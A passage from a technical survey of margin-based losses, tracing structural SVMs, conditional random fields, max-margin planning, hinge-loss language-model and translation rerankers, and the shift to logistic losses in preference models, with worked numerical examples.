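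In their parsing experiment, they trained on 4,098 newspaper sentences of at most ten words and tested on 163 others. The features counted grammar rules. The baseline was a probabilistic grammar with rule probabilities estimated by maximum likelihood. The quality measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted tree nodes that are right with the share of true nodes that the parser finds. The two rescaled versions used 1 − F1 as the error.

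| Training method | Trees entirely correct | F1 | CPU hours | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 55.2% | 86.0 | 0 | none |
| Structural SVM, all errors equal | 58.9% | 86.2 | 1.2 | 7,494 |
| Structural SVM, slack rescaling | 58.9% | 88.5 | 3.4 | 8,043 |
| Structural SVM, margin rescaling | 58.3% | 88.4 | 3.5 | 7,117 |

(All three SVMs penalized the square of the slack, a variant of the loss above.)

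About two constraints per sentence were enough. In the rescaled versions, solving the SVM problem took 10% to 18% of the running time. Most of the rest went to the search for violated constraints, which the paper describes as rather naive.

The margin alone raised F1 only from 86.0 to 86.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from treating some wrong trees as worse than others during training, and the improvement over the probabilistic grammar was statistically significant. The gain in entirely correct trees was about six sentences out of 163. The two rescalings differed by 0.1 points of F1 and about one sentence, so the weakness attributed to margin rescaling had no visible effect here.

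The original algorithm was slow on large training sets. *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs* (Joachims, Finley and Yu, 2009) later introduced a version that was typically several orders of magnitude faster than conventional training methods on large datasets.

Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, studied a case where no exact search exists because every label interacts with every other. For example, a news article can have several topics, and some topics tend to occur together. A greedy search, which changes one label at a time, looks at only some of the possible outputs. It can miss one that violates a constraint, and then the algorithm stops before all the constraints are met.

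Finley and Joachims compared such searches with relaxations, which search a larger set that also contains outputs with half-assigned labels. Because this set includes every real output, the final weights satisfy all the real constraints to within ε. But the outputs with half-assigned labels add constraints of their own, which may lead to a worse solution than exact training would find. In the experiments, training was more reliable with relaxations.

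### Conditional random fields

Lafferty and colleagues had already extended the logistic loss to whole sequences in 2001. Their conditional random field (CRF) turns scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(s(y)) over all possible outputs. Training maximizes the probability of the correct output, so the loss for one example is

log Z − s(correct).

If the only possible outputs are the correct one and one other, Z = exp(s(correct)) + exp(s(other)), and the loss simplifies to log(1 + exp(−Δ)), the logistic pairwise loss. A CRF therefore relates to the Bradley–Terry model roughly as a structural SVM relates to a ranking SVM.

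The structured hinge loss uses a maximum over outputs, while the CRF loss uses log Z, a smooth version of the maximum. If the three outputs scored earlier (2.0, 1.5 and 0.5) are the only ones, the CRF gives the correct output a probability of 0.55, A 0.33 and B 0.12, and the loss is 0.60. Its gradient raises the correct score with a strength of 0.45 and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Every wrong output therefore has some influence, and those with the highest scores have the most. The number of errors in an output has no effect, since the loss contains no error term.

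Computing Z means summing over all outputs. For label sequences, this is about as easy as finding the best one, because the sum can be computed by multiplying matrices of exponentiated scores along the sentence, with one matrix for each pair of neighboring labels. In other problems, the sum may be much harder to compute than the maximum. For example, a route planner finds one best path without summing over all the others.

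Because a CRF assigns probabilities to whole sequences, it avoids a weakness of an earlier kind of model, which assigned probabilities to each next label given the current one. In the earlier model, if a label had only one possible successor, that successor got a probability of 1 whatever the next word was. Lafferty and colleagues built an artificial task to expose this weakness, and the earlier model had an error rate of 42% against 4.6% for the CRF. The difference was smaller on part-of-speech tagging of newspaper text with 45 tags, where the error rates were 6.37% and 5.55%.

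Is the hinge loss or the logistic loss better for structured outputs? The early evidence doesn't settle it. Tsochantaridis and colleagues compared the two on finding names in 300 sentences of Spanish news, with these error rates:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 9.36% |
| Perceptron | 5.94% |
| Conditional random field | 5.17% |
| Structural SVM | 5.08% |

They take the last two rows as a sign of the benefit of a large margin. That is hard to accept. The difference is 0.09 points, while their own figures for the SVM vary by about 0.6 points either way. The SVM and the perceptron also used a kernel that combined pairs of features. (The two rescalings performed alike on this task, since nearly all the important violators had just one wrong label, and with one error the two losses are identical.)

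Nguyen and Guo tuned each method in *Comparisons of Sequence Labeling Algorithms and Extensions* (2007) and found that structural SVMs did better than CRFs, max-margin Markov networks and three other methods. Critics soon objected that the methods had different internal features, which makes the comparison a poor test of the losses. The handwriting result from Taskar and colleagues is stronger evidence for the hinge loss, although their version, unlike the CRF, also used the number of wrong letters in training.

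### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, used the structured hinge loss to learn what a robot should avoid. An outdoor robot typically has a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map, given a cost for each cell. Sensors can detect whether a cell is grassy or steep, but someone has to decide what cost to assign to grass or a slope. Engineers usually set these costs by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved well. It is often much easier to draw the path the robot should have taken.

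In this method, the demonstrated path is the correct output, and a path's score is the negative of its total cost. The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, so the score is linear in the weights. The error of a path can be the number of cells on it that the teacher didn't visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count so that paths close to the teacher's were also acceptable. The loss is the same as in margin rescaling, plus a penalty on the weights.

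The algorithm finds the worst violator by subtracting 1 from the cost of every cell the teacher didn't visit and running the ordinary planner on the altered map. It then adjusts the weights to raise the cost of features on the planner's path and lower the cost of those on the teacher's path.

Suppose the teacher follows a road for 10 cells instead of taking a shortcut across 6 cells of grass. Road and grass cells both start with a cost of 2. With a learning rate of 0.05 and no weight penalty, each update lowers the cost of a road cell by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and raises the cost of a grass cell by 6 × 0.05 = 0.3.

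| Updates | Road, per cell | Grass, per cell | Road route | Shortcut | Shortcut with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | 17.4 | 11.4 |

After two updates, the planner already chooses the road on the true map, where the road totals 10 and the shortcut 15.6. But the gap of 5.6 is less than the required margin of 6, so the discounted shortcut still has the lower total and training makes one more update. After that, the loss is zero.

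Unlike the cutting-plane algorithm, this procedure doesn't store constraints. It finds one violated constraint, uses it to take a step, and then discards it, which is closer to how people train neural networks. It works with any fast planner, even on maps where the full SVM problem would be too large to write down.

The margin also solves a problem with learning costs from behavior. If every cell has zero cost, all paths have the same total cost, so any demonstration is optimal. This is the flat-score problem from ranking with m = 0, and the margin removes it in the same way. Using a margin that scales with the error, Ratliff and colleagues proved an upper bound on the total error when maps arrive one at a time. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the map, as it would if every wrong path had the same margin.

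Their experiments were mostly visual. In one, a planner trained on a single demonstrated path on a satellite image learned to keep to roads in a different area. When the demonstrated path kept to the trees instead, the planner learned to do the same. In another experiment, which used laser data from a helicopter, the planner learned to use roads and avoid buildings and grass.

For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next step. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Even at 85%, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only about 20% if the mistakes are independent. They also fitted costs to regions that a person had labeled as low, medium or high cost. This worked better than the classifier but clearly worse than max-margin training, even though that person had already seen the costs that the max-margin method learned.

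### From all outputs to pairs

The pairwise hinge loss is what remains of the structured hinge loss when the set of candidates shrinks to two. If the only outputs are the correct one and y, margin rescaling gives

max(0, error(y) − Δ(y)),

which is max(0, m − Δ) with m = error(y). Later pairwise losses for neural networks kept the hinge. Some also kept margins that depend on the error, by setting m from a translation-quality measure or from the distance between two candidates in a ranking. Many training procedures kept a weaker form of the worst violator as well, in the shape of hard negatives: wrong outputs that the current model scores highly. Trainers pick these from a limited pool, and they often average the loss over many pairs instead of taking the single worst one.

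The pairwise losses dropped the search over all outputs. When a neural network reads a whole text, its score doesn't break down into neighboring parts, so neither Viterbi nor CKY applies. Preference data are a further obstacle because a program can count the errors in any labeling of a sentence once it has the correct labels, but a person's choice between two answers gives no error for a third answer that nobody has judged.

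Without the search, a loss of zero guarantees less. When the structured hinge loss is zero on an example, the correct output beats every possible rival by the required margin. A pairwise loss of zero means only that the preferred output beats the ones it was paired with. In the example with A and B, training could push both below the margin while an unlisted output with a score of 2.4 still ranked first. This does little harm to a reranker that chooses from the same kind of list it was trained on. The risk is greater when developers train another model to produce outputs with high scores, because that training is itself a search that can reach outputs no pair covered.

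## 2008 to 2021: margin losses for neural language models and rerankers

Preference pairs can be made from ordinary text without human labels. In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) took 11-word windows from the English Wikipedia and made a corrupted copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. They used the pairwise hinge loss with m = 1 to train a neural network to score the real window at least 1 above the corrupted copy. Wikipedia's 631 million words gave a practically endless supply of pairs.

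### Scores instead of word probabilities

Collobert and Weston called their network a language model, although language models normally give the probability of each possible next word and theirs only scored windows of text. Turning scores into probabilities requires a sum Z like the one in a conditional random field, but taken over every word in the dictionary instead of over label sequences. Because each run of the network scored one whole window, finding Z for the middle position would have taken 30,000 runs, one for each word. The hinge loss needs two runs, one for the real window and one for the copy.

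The follow-up paper, *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), adds a second argument. The most frequent phrases largely determine the value of the usual probability-based loss, but rare grammatical phrases matter just as much for learning syntax. This only partly supports the hinge loss, because its training windows also come from running text, where common phrases appear more often. However, a common phrase stops adding to the hinge loss once it outscores its spoiled copies by 1.

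A random replacement sometimes fits well. If "dog" replaces "cat", the loss still treats the new window as worse. But "dog" is the real word in many similar windows, so training sometimes lowers its score in such contexts and sometimes raises it, and the network ends up scoring the two words about equally. The easiest way to do this is to represent them with similar numbers.

The training was meant to produce the network's first layer, a table with a vector of, for example, 50 numbers for each word. Training adjusted this table along with the rest of the network. After about a week on one computer, the nearest neighbors of "France" were Spain, Italy and Russia, and those of "scratched" were smashed, ripped and brushed. Collobert and Weston then discarded the network's scores and used the table as the starting point for other tasks. The hardest was semantic role labeling, which marks who did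 what to whom in a sentence. With 50-number vectors, a network trained on labeling alone had an error rate of 17.33% per word, while one that started from the table and kept training on both labeling and the original task reached 14.30%. The best earlier systems had an error rate of about 16.4%. Learning related words from WordNet, a hand-compiled database, helped less (15.17%).

The 2011 experiments used larger dictionaries and took seven weeks of training in total. Starting from the resulting vectors raised the F1 score for finding names from 81.5 to 88.7 and for labeling semantic roles from 71.0 to 74.2. The baseline networks had no such pretraining, so these gains show the value of unlabeled text but provide little evidence about the hinge loss.

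The logistic loss soon replaced the hinge loss for training word vectors. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling, which trains word vectors to tell a word's real neighbors from random words. Its loss is binary cross-entropy on single examples, with real neighbors labeled good and random words labeled bad. Like the hinge loss, it avoids the sum over the dictionary but doesn't guarantee usable word probabilities, even though it is smooth. Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, shows that negative sampling isn't a general-purpose way to estimate probabilities but is still useful for learning word vectors, which hardly depend on them. Noise-contrastive estimation, a closely related method, can estimate probabilities in general, but it also requires the probability of drawing each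 random word.

### When the likelier transcript is wrong

A decade later, researchers applied the hinge loss to language models whose scores were probabilities. Speech recognizers and translation systems often produce a list of candidates, and a separate language model helps choose among them. Each candidate's final score is a weighted sum of the original system's score and the language model's log-probability for the whole sentence. Developers usually trained that language model for low perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 200 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 200 equally likely words.

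*Large Margin Neural Language Model* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a language model preferring a speech recognizer's error to the correct transcript. The correct transcript of a *Wall Street Journal* sentence includes the words "its defeat is confirmed", but the recognizer produced "a decade as concerns". The language model gave the correct sentence a log-probability of −116.52 and the wrong one −112.65. The score gap, correct minus wrong, is −3.87, so the model assigned the wrong sentence about 48 times the probability. This preference matched the model's training text, where "a decade as" occurs 2,280 times and "its defeat is" only 24 times. The model had not been trained on recognizer errors, so it had not learned to distinguish them from real sentences.

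The obvious remedy is to raise the probability of each reference (the correct transcript) and lower that of the wrong candidates. Huang and colleagues first tried this directly, minimizing

−log p(reference) + average of log p(candidate),

where the average runs over the wrong candidates for that reference. With the log-probability as the score s, this is just the average of −Δ. It is a hinge loss without the flat part.

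If a reference has two wrong candidates, with score gaps of 50 and −3, the loss is −23.5. Lowering either candidate's score by 10 reduces the loss by 5, although only the second candidate is in the wrong order. The loss also has no lower bound. A log-probability can't rise above 0, so the reference in the earlier example could gain at most 116.52, but a wrong candidate's log-probability can fall without limit. In the experiment, which used 256 candidates for each training sentence, the loss was unstable and kept falling below zero. A negative loss means that the average gap on the training pairs was positive. But on held-out sentences the gaps were spread evenly around zero, so the model had learned almost nothing useful about which transcript was better.

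When the same experiment used the hinge loss with m = 1, the loss fell steadily toward zero, and the gaps on held-out sentences shifted clearly to the positive side. In the example with gaps of 50 and −3, the first pair has zero loss and the second has a loss of 4, so only the second pair affects the model's update. Because the scores are log-probabilities, a margin of 1 requires the reference to be at least e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the candidate.

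### Two versions and three tests

Huang and colleagues trained two versions of the model. The first compares the reference with each wrong candidate. The second also compares the candidates with one another. It sorts them by word error rate (or translation quality) and requires every better sentence to score at least 1 above every worse one. With 256 candidates, the first version has 256 pairs per sentence and the second has 32,896. The second version is appealing for real use because the list often contains no perfect transcript, and the model has to find the least bad one.

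They tested both on newspaper sentences read aloud, on a harder set drawn from 10,000 hours of noisy and often accented speech, and on Chinese-to-English translation. Word error rate is the percentage of words that are wrong. BLEU measures how much a translation's short word sequences overlap with those in human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The "adapted" model is the ordinary one after further perplexity training on correct text from the task.

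| Language model used to rescore | Newspaper: word error, perplexity | Noisy speech: word error, perplexity | Translation: BLEU, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69% | 20.90% | 31.52 |
| Ordinary | 6.59%, 205 | 20.07%, 253 | 32.17, 137 |
| Adapted | 6.34%, 158 | 20.03%, 226 | 31.97, 89 |
| Hinge, reference against candidates | 5.56%, 564 | 19.62%, 2,095 | 33.11, 3.7 million |
| Hinge, all pairs | 5.48%, 348 | 19.49%, 1,153 | 33.13, 1.1 million |

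(The newspaper results are for the test set eval92.)

The hinge models chose better sentences on all three tests but had worse perplexity on all three. The language model's vocabulary had 400,000 words, so a model that gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 400,000. The two best rerankers of translations had a higher perplexity than that.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement in speech recognition came from the hinge loss itself. The adapted model is the fairer baseline, since it had also seen text from the task. Compared with it, the all-pairs version reduced word error by 0.86 points on the newspaper test and 0.54 on the noisy speech. But the hinge models had seen thousands of the recognizer's mistakes, while the adapted model had seen only correct sentences. Huang and colleagues suspect that their models learned to compensate for the recognizer's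 weaknesses, which seems likely. A model trained with a logistic pairwise loss on the same candidates could have learned that too, but the experiments don't include one. Comparing all the candidates with one another took far more computation than comparing each with the reference, and improved the results very little.

### Where the probability went

Individual test sentences show how the ranking could improve while perplexity got worse. One reference ends with "says jaime bonilla vice secretary general", and a wrong transcript has "jm bonier" in place of the name and one other error. These are the log-probabilities from the ordinary model and from the version that compares the reference with the candidates:

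| | Ordinary model | Hinge model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −105.80 | −122.93 |
| Wrong transcript | −103.13 | −141.94 |
| Score gap | −2.67 | 19.01 |

The hinge model ranks the two sentences correctly, but it does so by lowering both scores. The reference's score fell by 17 and the wrong transcript's by 39. A fall of 17 over 16 words is about 1 per word, which multiplies perplexity by nearly 3. That agrees well with the rise from 205 to 564 on the whole test set.

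The loss allows this because subtracting 17 from both scores leaves the gap unchanged. The shift would be harmless for a scorer with no zero point. But a language model's probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible sentences, so any probability that the reference and its rivals lose must go to sentences that were in no training pair. A system that only chooses from a list never has to score those sentences, but one that generated text from the same model would encounter them constantly, and its output would probably be poor.

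The hinge loss did correct one known fault of summed log-probabilities. Each extra word adds another negative number, so an ordinary language model tends to favor short sentences. For another test sentence, the ordinary model scored a transcript missing two words at −144.53, slightly above the reference at −144.74. The hinge model scored the reference about 10 higher than that transcript.

So a good ranker can be a poor probability model. Perplexity can still help in choosing a language model, though. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) paired many language models trained in the usual way with the same modern speech recognizer. Among the better models, halving the perplexity went with about 17% fewer word errors. The relation did not hold when they altered a model's probabilities after training. Making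 one model's predictions sharper or flatter changed its perplexity by a factor of four, from 34 to 135, while the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. Such a change mostly scales all the score gaps together, and they largely cancelled it by retuning the language model's weight in the final score each time.

Some of the rise in perplexity under the hinge loss may be harmless in this way, because sharper predictions are one way to widen gaps. But sharpening can't explain the whole rise for translation, since flattening the predictions completely would still leave a perplexity of 400,000, thousands of times that of the ordinary model.

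### Energy-based reranking of translations

One approach is to let one network generate candidates and another rank them. *Energy-Based Reranking* (Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues, 2021) started from the observation that when a translation system trained on likelihood draws many random samples for a sentence, some often have a much higher BLEU score than the output of beam search, the standard procedure for finding a high-probability translation. The system can generate better translations, but its probabilities don't identify them.

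They left the translation system as it was and trained a second network to choose among its samples. The network gives each translation an energy, the negative of its score. It never has to produce a probability. For two samples of the same sentence, the loss is the pairwise hinge with the margin

m = α × (BLEU of the better sample − BLEU of the worse one),

where α is a constant, set to 10. BLEU requires a human translation to compare with, which exists for the training sentences but not for new ones. The network therefore learns to reproduce BLEU's ordering without seeing the reference.

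This margin grows with the error, as in structured prediction, but is applied to pairs. For three samples with BLEU scores of 40, 35 and 20, the required gaps between first and second, second and third, and first and third are in the ratio 5 : 15 : 20. A score equal to α times BLEU meets all three requirements exactly, so they are consistent. A fixed margin of 1, as in the all-pairs language model, would require as large a gap between samples with BLEU scores of 40 and 39.9 as between samples with 40 and 20. BLEU is a crude measure, and a difference of 0.1 on a single sentence means almost nothing, so a required gap close to zero is reasonable there.

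The version that took both the source sentence and the translation as input improved BLEU by 3.7 points on a German–English test, 3.37 on Sinhala–English and 1.4 on a larger English–German test. Another version took only the translation, so it could score fluency but could not check the meaning against the source. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that including human translations in the training pairs made the reranker worse. This is probably because human translations are easy to tell from machine output, and a network that learns this distinction learns little about ordering the machine's own samples, which is its only task in use. By contrast, every training pair for the first version of the large margin language model contained a reference.

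The gains are large, but BLEU supplied both the training signal and the test, so part of the improvement may reflect BLEU's quirks more than better translations. The baseline also had no such reranker. Also in 2021, Lee, Auli and Ranzato reported improvements of up to 4 BLEU over beam search with a different reranker in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having any separate ranker.

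Separating the two jobs takes time because the system must generate and score many translations for every sentence. The alternative is to apply the margin to the generator. Sam Wiseman and Alexander Rush had done this for translation in 2016, as Huang and colleagues mention, by requiring the reference to score at least 1 above a low-ranked candidate in the beam search. Starting in 2022, researchers returned to the idea, using hinge losses to calibrate a language model's likelihoods to preferences.

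Translation systems still mostly keep generation and ranking separate. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, the field's main annual competition, used reranking either to choose their output or to build training data. The rankers have changed, however. For the 2026 round, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompted a general-purpose language model instead of using a trained scorer. The model compares eight candidates two at a time, in both orders, which takes 56 calls. On English-to-Chinese translations from the previous year, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.22 for the model they chose and 0.05 for the best of the standard scorers, which rate one translation at a time. On English-to-Russian, it was 0.31 and 0.09. The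 judges and the scorers were different models, so these figures don't separate the benefit of comparing pairs from the benefit of a more capable judge.

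## 2011 to 2022: why preference models adopted the logistic loss

The rerankers for speech and translation learned from automatic measures of quality, such as word error rate and BLEU. Many tasks have no such measure, so people have to judge which of two outputs is better. Early work on learning rewards from these judgments used the ranking SVM, but by 2022 the logistic loss was the usual choice. The papers that made the switch barely discuss the hinge loss, so most of the case for either loss has to come from working out what a model trained with it learns.

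### From ranking SVMs to the Bradley–Terry model

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train robots without a simulator or an expert able to demonstrate the task. The robot tries out a policy (a rule for choosing actions from sensor readings), and an expert ranks it among the policies tried so far. A program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical states and describes each policy by the share of time the robot spends in each state. A ranking SVM with a margin of 1 and C = 1 then learns a weight for each state. The robot searches for a policy that scores well under these weights and differs from the earlier ones, then shows it to the expert.

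In a maze where a fixed rule stood in for the expert, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when the search used only the expert's verdicts, without a learned score. The ranking SVM suited this setting well because the scorer was linear, the comparisons were few and the verdicts never contradicted each other.

Akrour and colleagues also worked out what the SVM learns in a simple test case, a row of states where the expert prefers whichever policy gets further to the right. Each policy scores exactly 1 more than the policy ranked just below it, whether it got one state further or ten, so the scores record the ranking but not how much better one policy is than the next.

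Christiano and colleagues describe their 2017 method as the same basic approach as Akrour's later work, scaled up to neural networks and deep reinforcement learning. They asked raters to compare short clips instead of whole attempts, which gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They also replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss. They justified this with a theory of how people choose, in which the reward is a hidden quantity that explains the rater's judgments. The theory uses a rule from psychology that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its value. They didn't test a hinge loss for comparison.

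The logistic loss had the practical benefit of letting a model learn from ties. When raters called two clips equally good, the pair got a target probability of one half, as in RankNet, so the loss was lowest at a gap of zero. If a tie counts as half a win for each clip, the hinge loss with m = 1 is exactly 1 for every gap between −1 and 1. Training on a tie would therefore keep the gap within the margin but would not pull it toward zero. Ties were fairly common when a program supplied the labels on Atari, because often neither clip earned any points.

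Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the loss from Christiano and colleagues to train preference models with up to 52 billion parameters. They acknowledge that it isn't the most natural loss for every task. If code either passes its tests or fails them, it would be better to predict whether each program is correct. For a multiple-choice question, it might be better to maximize the probability of the right answer among all the options. They used pairs anyway because they were mainly interested in preferences and because a single format made it easy to train a model on one kind of data and fine-tune it on another.

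Askell and colleagues therefore turned their discriminators into preference models. They made two texts from each true or false statement, one ending in the right label and one in the wrong label, and trained the scorer to prefer the first. For code, they paired a program that passes its tests with one for the same function that fails them.

Using one format helped with transfer. After training on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, the models could learn from far fewer examples. This worked best when the researchers converted the ranked pairs in that first stage into good-or-bad labels, probably because a model often has to unlearn one site's rankings before it can learn different ones.

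On tasks with degrees of quality, such as writing summaries, preference models chose much better than models trained only to imitate the better output. But on six tasks with right and wrong answers, the converted discriminators did only about as well as the imitation models. The pairwise loss, which Askell and colleagues had called unnatural for such tasks, may explain this, but they didn't train a discriminator on individual labels to check. For code, they suspect that the imitation models were hard to beat because they had already been trained on a lot of Python.

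They also used this loss to rank language models, fitting one score per model to about 6,000 human comparisons. They report the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points, or 0.58 in Bradley–Terry units, means winning 64% of comparisons. A hinge loss would not have produced a scale that converts score gaps into win rates.

### What each loss learns from one pair

Suppose that raters compare the same two responses many times and prefer one of them with probability p. The average logistic loss is then RankNet's loss with a target probability of p. Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, which means

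Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

The best gap is the logarithm of the odds, and applying σ to it gives back the probability. The average hinge loss is

p max(0, m − Δ) + (1 − p) max(0, m + Δ).

The expected margin loss has slope 1 − 2p when the gap between the two responses' scores is between −m and m, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. If p is above one half, the slope is negative, so the loss falls until the gap reaches m. Beyond m, only the term for raters who prefer the second response remains, and the loss rises again. The best gap is therefore m whether 52% or 99% of raters prefer the first response. If p is below one half, the best gap is −m.

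For the squared hinge, max(0, m − Δ)², setting the average slope to zero gives Δ = m(2p − 1), which does depend on p.

| Probability p | Best gap, logistic | Best gap, hinge (m = 1) | Best gap, squared hinge (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | no finite gap | 1 or more | 1 or more |

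Minimizing the hinge loss therefore shows which item is preferred, but not how strongly. Ranking a close pair correctly also lowers the average loss very little. At p = 0.52, the loss falls from 1 at a gap of zero to 0.96 at the best gap, whereas at p = 0.9 it falls from 1 to 0.2.

### Three responses and a false tie

If a model could set the gap for each pair of responses independently, the max-margin and logistic losses would both find the right winner in every pair. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Generalized Preference Optimization* about models that read both responses together, and conjecture that something similar holds in practice for models that score each response separately. But a model of the second kind gives each response one number, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

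Suppose that raters compare three responses equally often. A beats B with probability 0.9, and B beats C with probability 0.52. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 9 × 1.083 = 9.75, a probability of about 0.907. With m = 1, the hinge loss is lowest for each pair at a gap of 1, but the three gaps can't all be 1. These are the average hinge losses for three ways of scoring the responses:

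| Scores of A, B, C | Loss on A–B | Loss on B–C | Loss on A–C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.44 |

The scores in the top row minimize the loss, but they are equal for B and C even though raters slightly prefer B. Lowering C's score would reduce the loss on B–C by 0.04 per unit. But it would also widen the gap between A and C beyond the margin, where the 9.3% of raters who prefer C add 0.093 per unit. Raising B's score instead would increase the loss on A–B by even more. Changing the margin doesn't help, because it only rescales all three scores.

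The logistic loss gives scores of 2.28, 0.08 and 0, which fit all three pairs exactly because adding log-odds multiplies the odds. The squared hinge can't fit all three exactly, but its scores, about 0.82, 0.03 and 0, are in the right order.

The tie matters little in this example because B and C are nearly equal. If B beat C slightly more often, about 54% of the time, the tie would break and the best hinge scores for A, B and C would jump to 2, 1 and 0. The gap between B and C would then be as large as the gap between A and B, which is arguably a worse distortion than the tie. A tie can also hide a larger preference. If the comparison included five responses as good as A, the tie would last until B beat C about 64% of the time, because lowering C's score would add to the loss on five pairs.

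Gao and Zhou (2012) proved in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that the pairwise hinge loss is not consistent with AUC. AUC is the probability that a scorer ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. A loss is consistent with AUC if minimizing it on unlimited data, with no restriction on the scorer, always leads to the best possible AUC. Their proof uses three items, each with some probability of being labeled positive, for which the scores that minimize the hinge loss contain a tie. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.52 and 0.5, the last two items get equal scores.

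The problem comes from the corner in the hinge loss, where the slope jumps from −1 to 0 at the margin. A gap can stay at that corner despite weak preferences elsewhere, whereas with a smooth loss even a weak preference shifts the gaps a little. Gao and Zhou prove that the logistic loss and the squared hinge are both consistent with AUC, and so is a hinge loss with its corner slightly rounded. The plain hinge is also consistent if no item's label is uncertain, so that labels never contradict one another.

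In their setting, the odds between items always multiply as in the Bradley–Terry model. Human preferences need not work that way, and Gao and Zhou mention earlier work that found the logistic loss inconsistent in a different ranking problem. A small example shows how the loss can fail. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A should rank first because it beats each of the others more often than not.

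When each pair is compared equally often, setting the slopes of the logistic loss to zero makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number, so the scores follow the overall win rates. B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins 55.5%, so the logistic loss ranks B first. The hinge loss scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. Neither loss recovers the majority's order here, though B is a reasonable choice for first place.

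### When every pair has one label

These derivations assume many comparisons of the same responses, which preference data rarely contain. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset of N responses has only N/2 comparisons, with each response in one of them. The observed win frequency in every pair is then 0 or 1, and no finite score gap minimizes the logistic loss for a frequency of 1.

A scorer produces useful probabilities only if it is constrained. If it must give similar responses similar scores, then conflicting labels on similar pairs act like repeated comparisons of one pair. A network flexible enough to memorize every label is not constrained in this way and becomes overconfident. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this with a penalty on the weights, which they adjusted to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

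When the scorer can order all the training pairs correctly, training with the logistic loss keeps widening the score gaps indefinitely, which Tang and colleagues see as a weakness compared with losses that flatten quickly. However, the order of new outputs depends only on the proportions between scores, which can settle even as the scores grow. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when gradient descent trains a linear scorer with the logistic loss, the direction of the weights converges to the one that gives the widest gap, which is also the direction an SVM finds. Rosset and colleagues had already shown this for a weight penalty that shrinks toward zero, but the 2018 result requires no penalty.

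Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the widest-gap direction extremely slowly, as the two-pair example from the ranking SVM shows. In that example, each pair differs in only one feature, and the widest-gap direction has a second weight five times the first. The table shows gradient descent on the total logistic loss, starting from zero with very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The last column is again the score gap for the new pair, which equals the first weight minus the second.

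| Training time | First weight | Second weight | Second ÷ first | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.53 | 1.43 | −1.96 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 29.9 | 3.25 | −20.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 53.0 | 3.83 | −39.2 |

The ratio is still well below 5 at the end. The predicted winner of the new pair changes somewhere between the first two rows, so stopping early acts like the strong weight penalty in the SVM version. The size of a score can mean very little on such data. In the final row, a gap of 39 corresponds to near certainty, even though the model was trained on only two pairs.

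With the hinge loss, the same procedure reaches weights of 1 and 5 at time 25 and stops there. These weights lie exactly in the widest-gap direction only because the two pairs involve separate features. In general, training with a hinge loss and no weight penalty stops at the first weights that satisfy the margin. The theorem about the logistic loss covers only linear scorers, and a reward model fine-tuned end to end is not linear. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the two losses to behave alike on clean data, but it does not guarantee that they will.

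### Wrong labels

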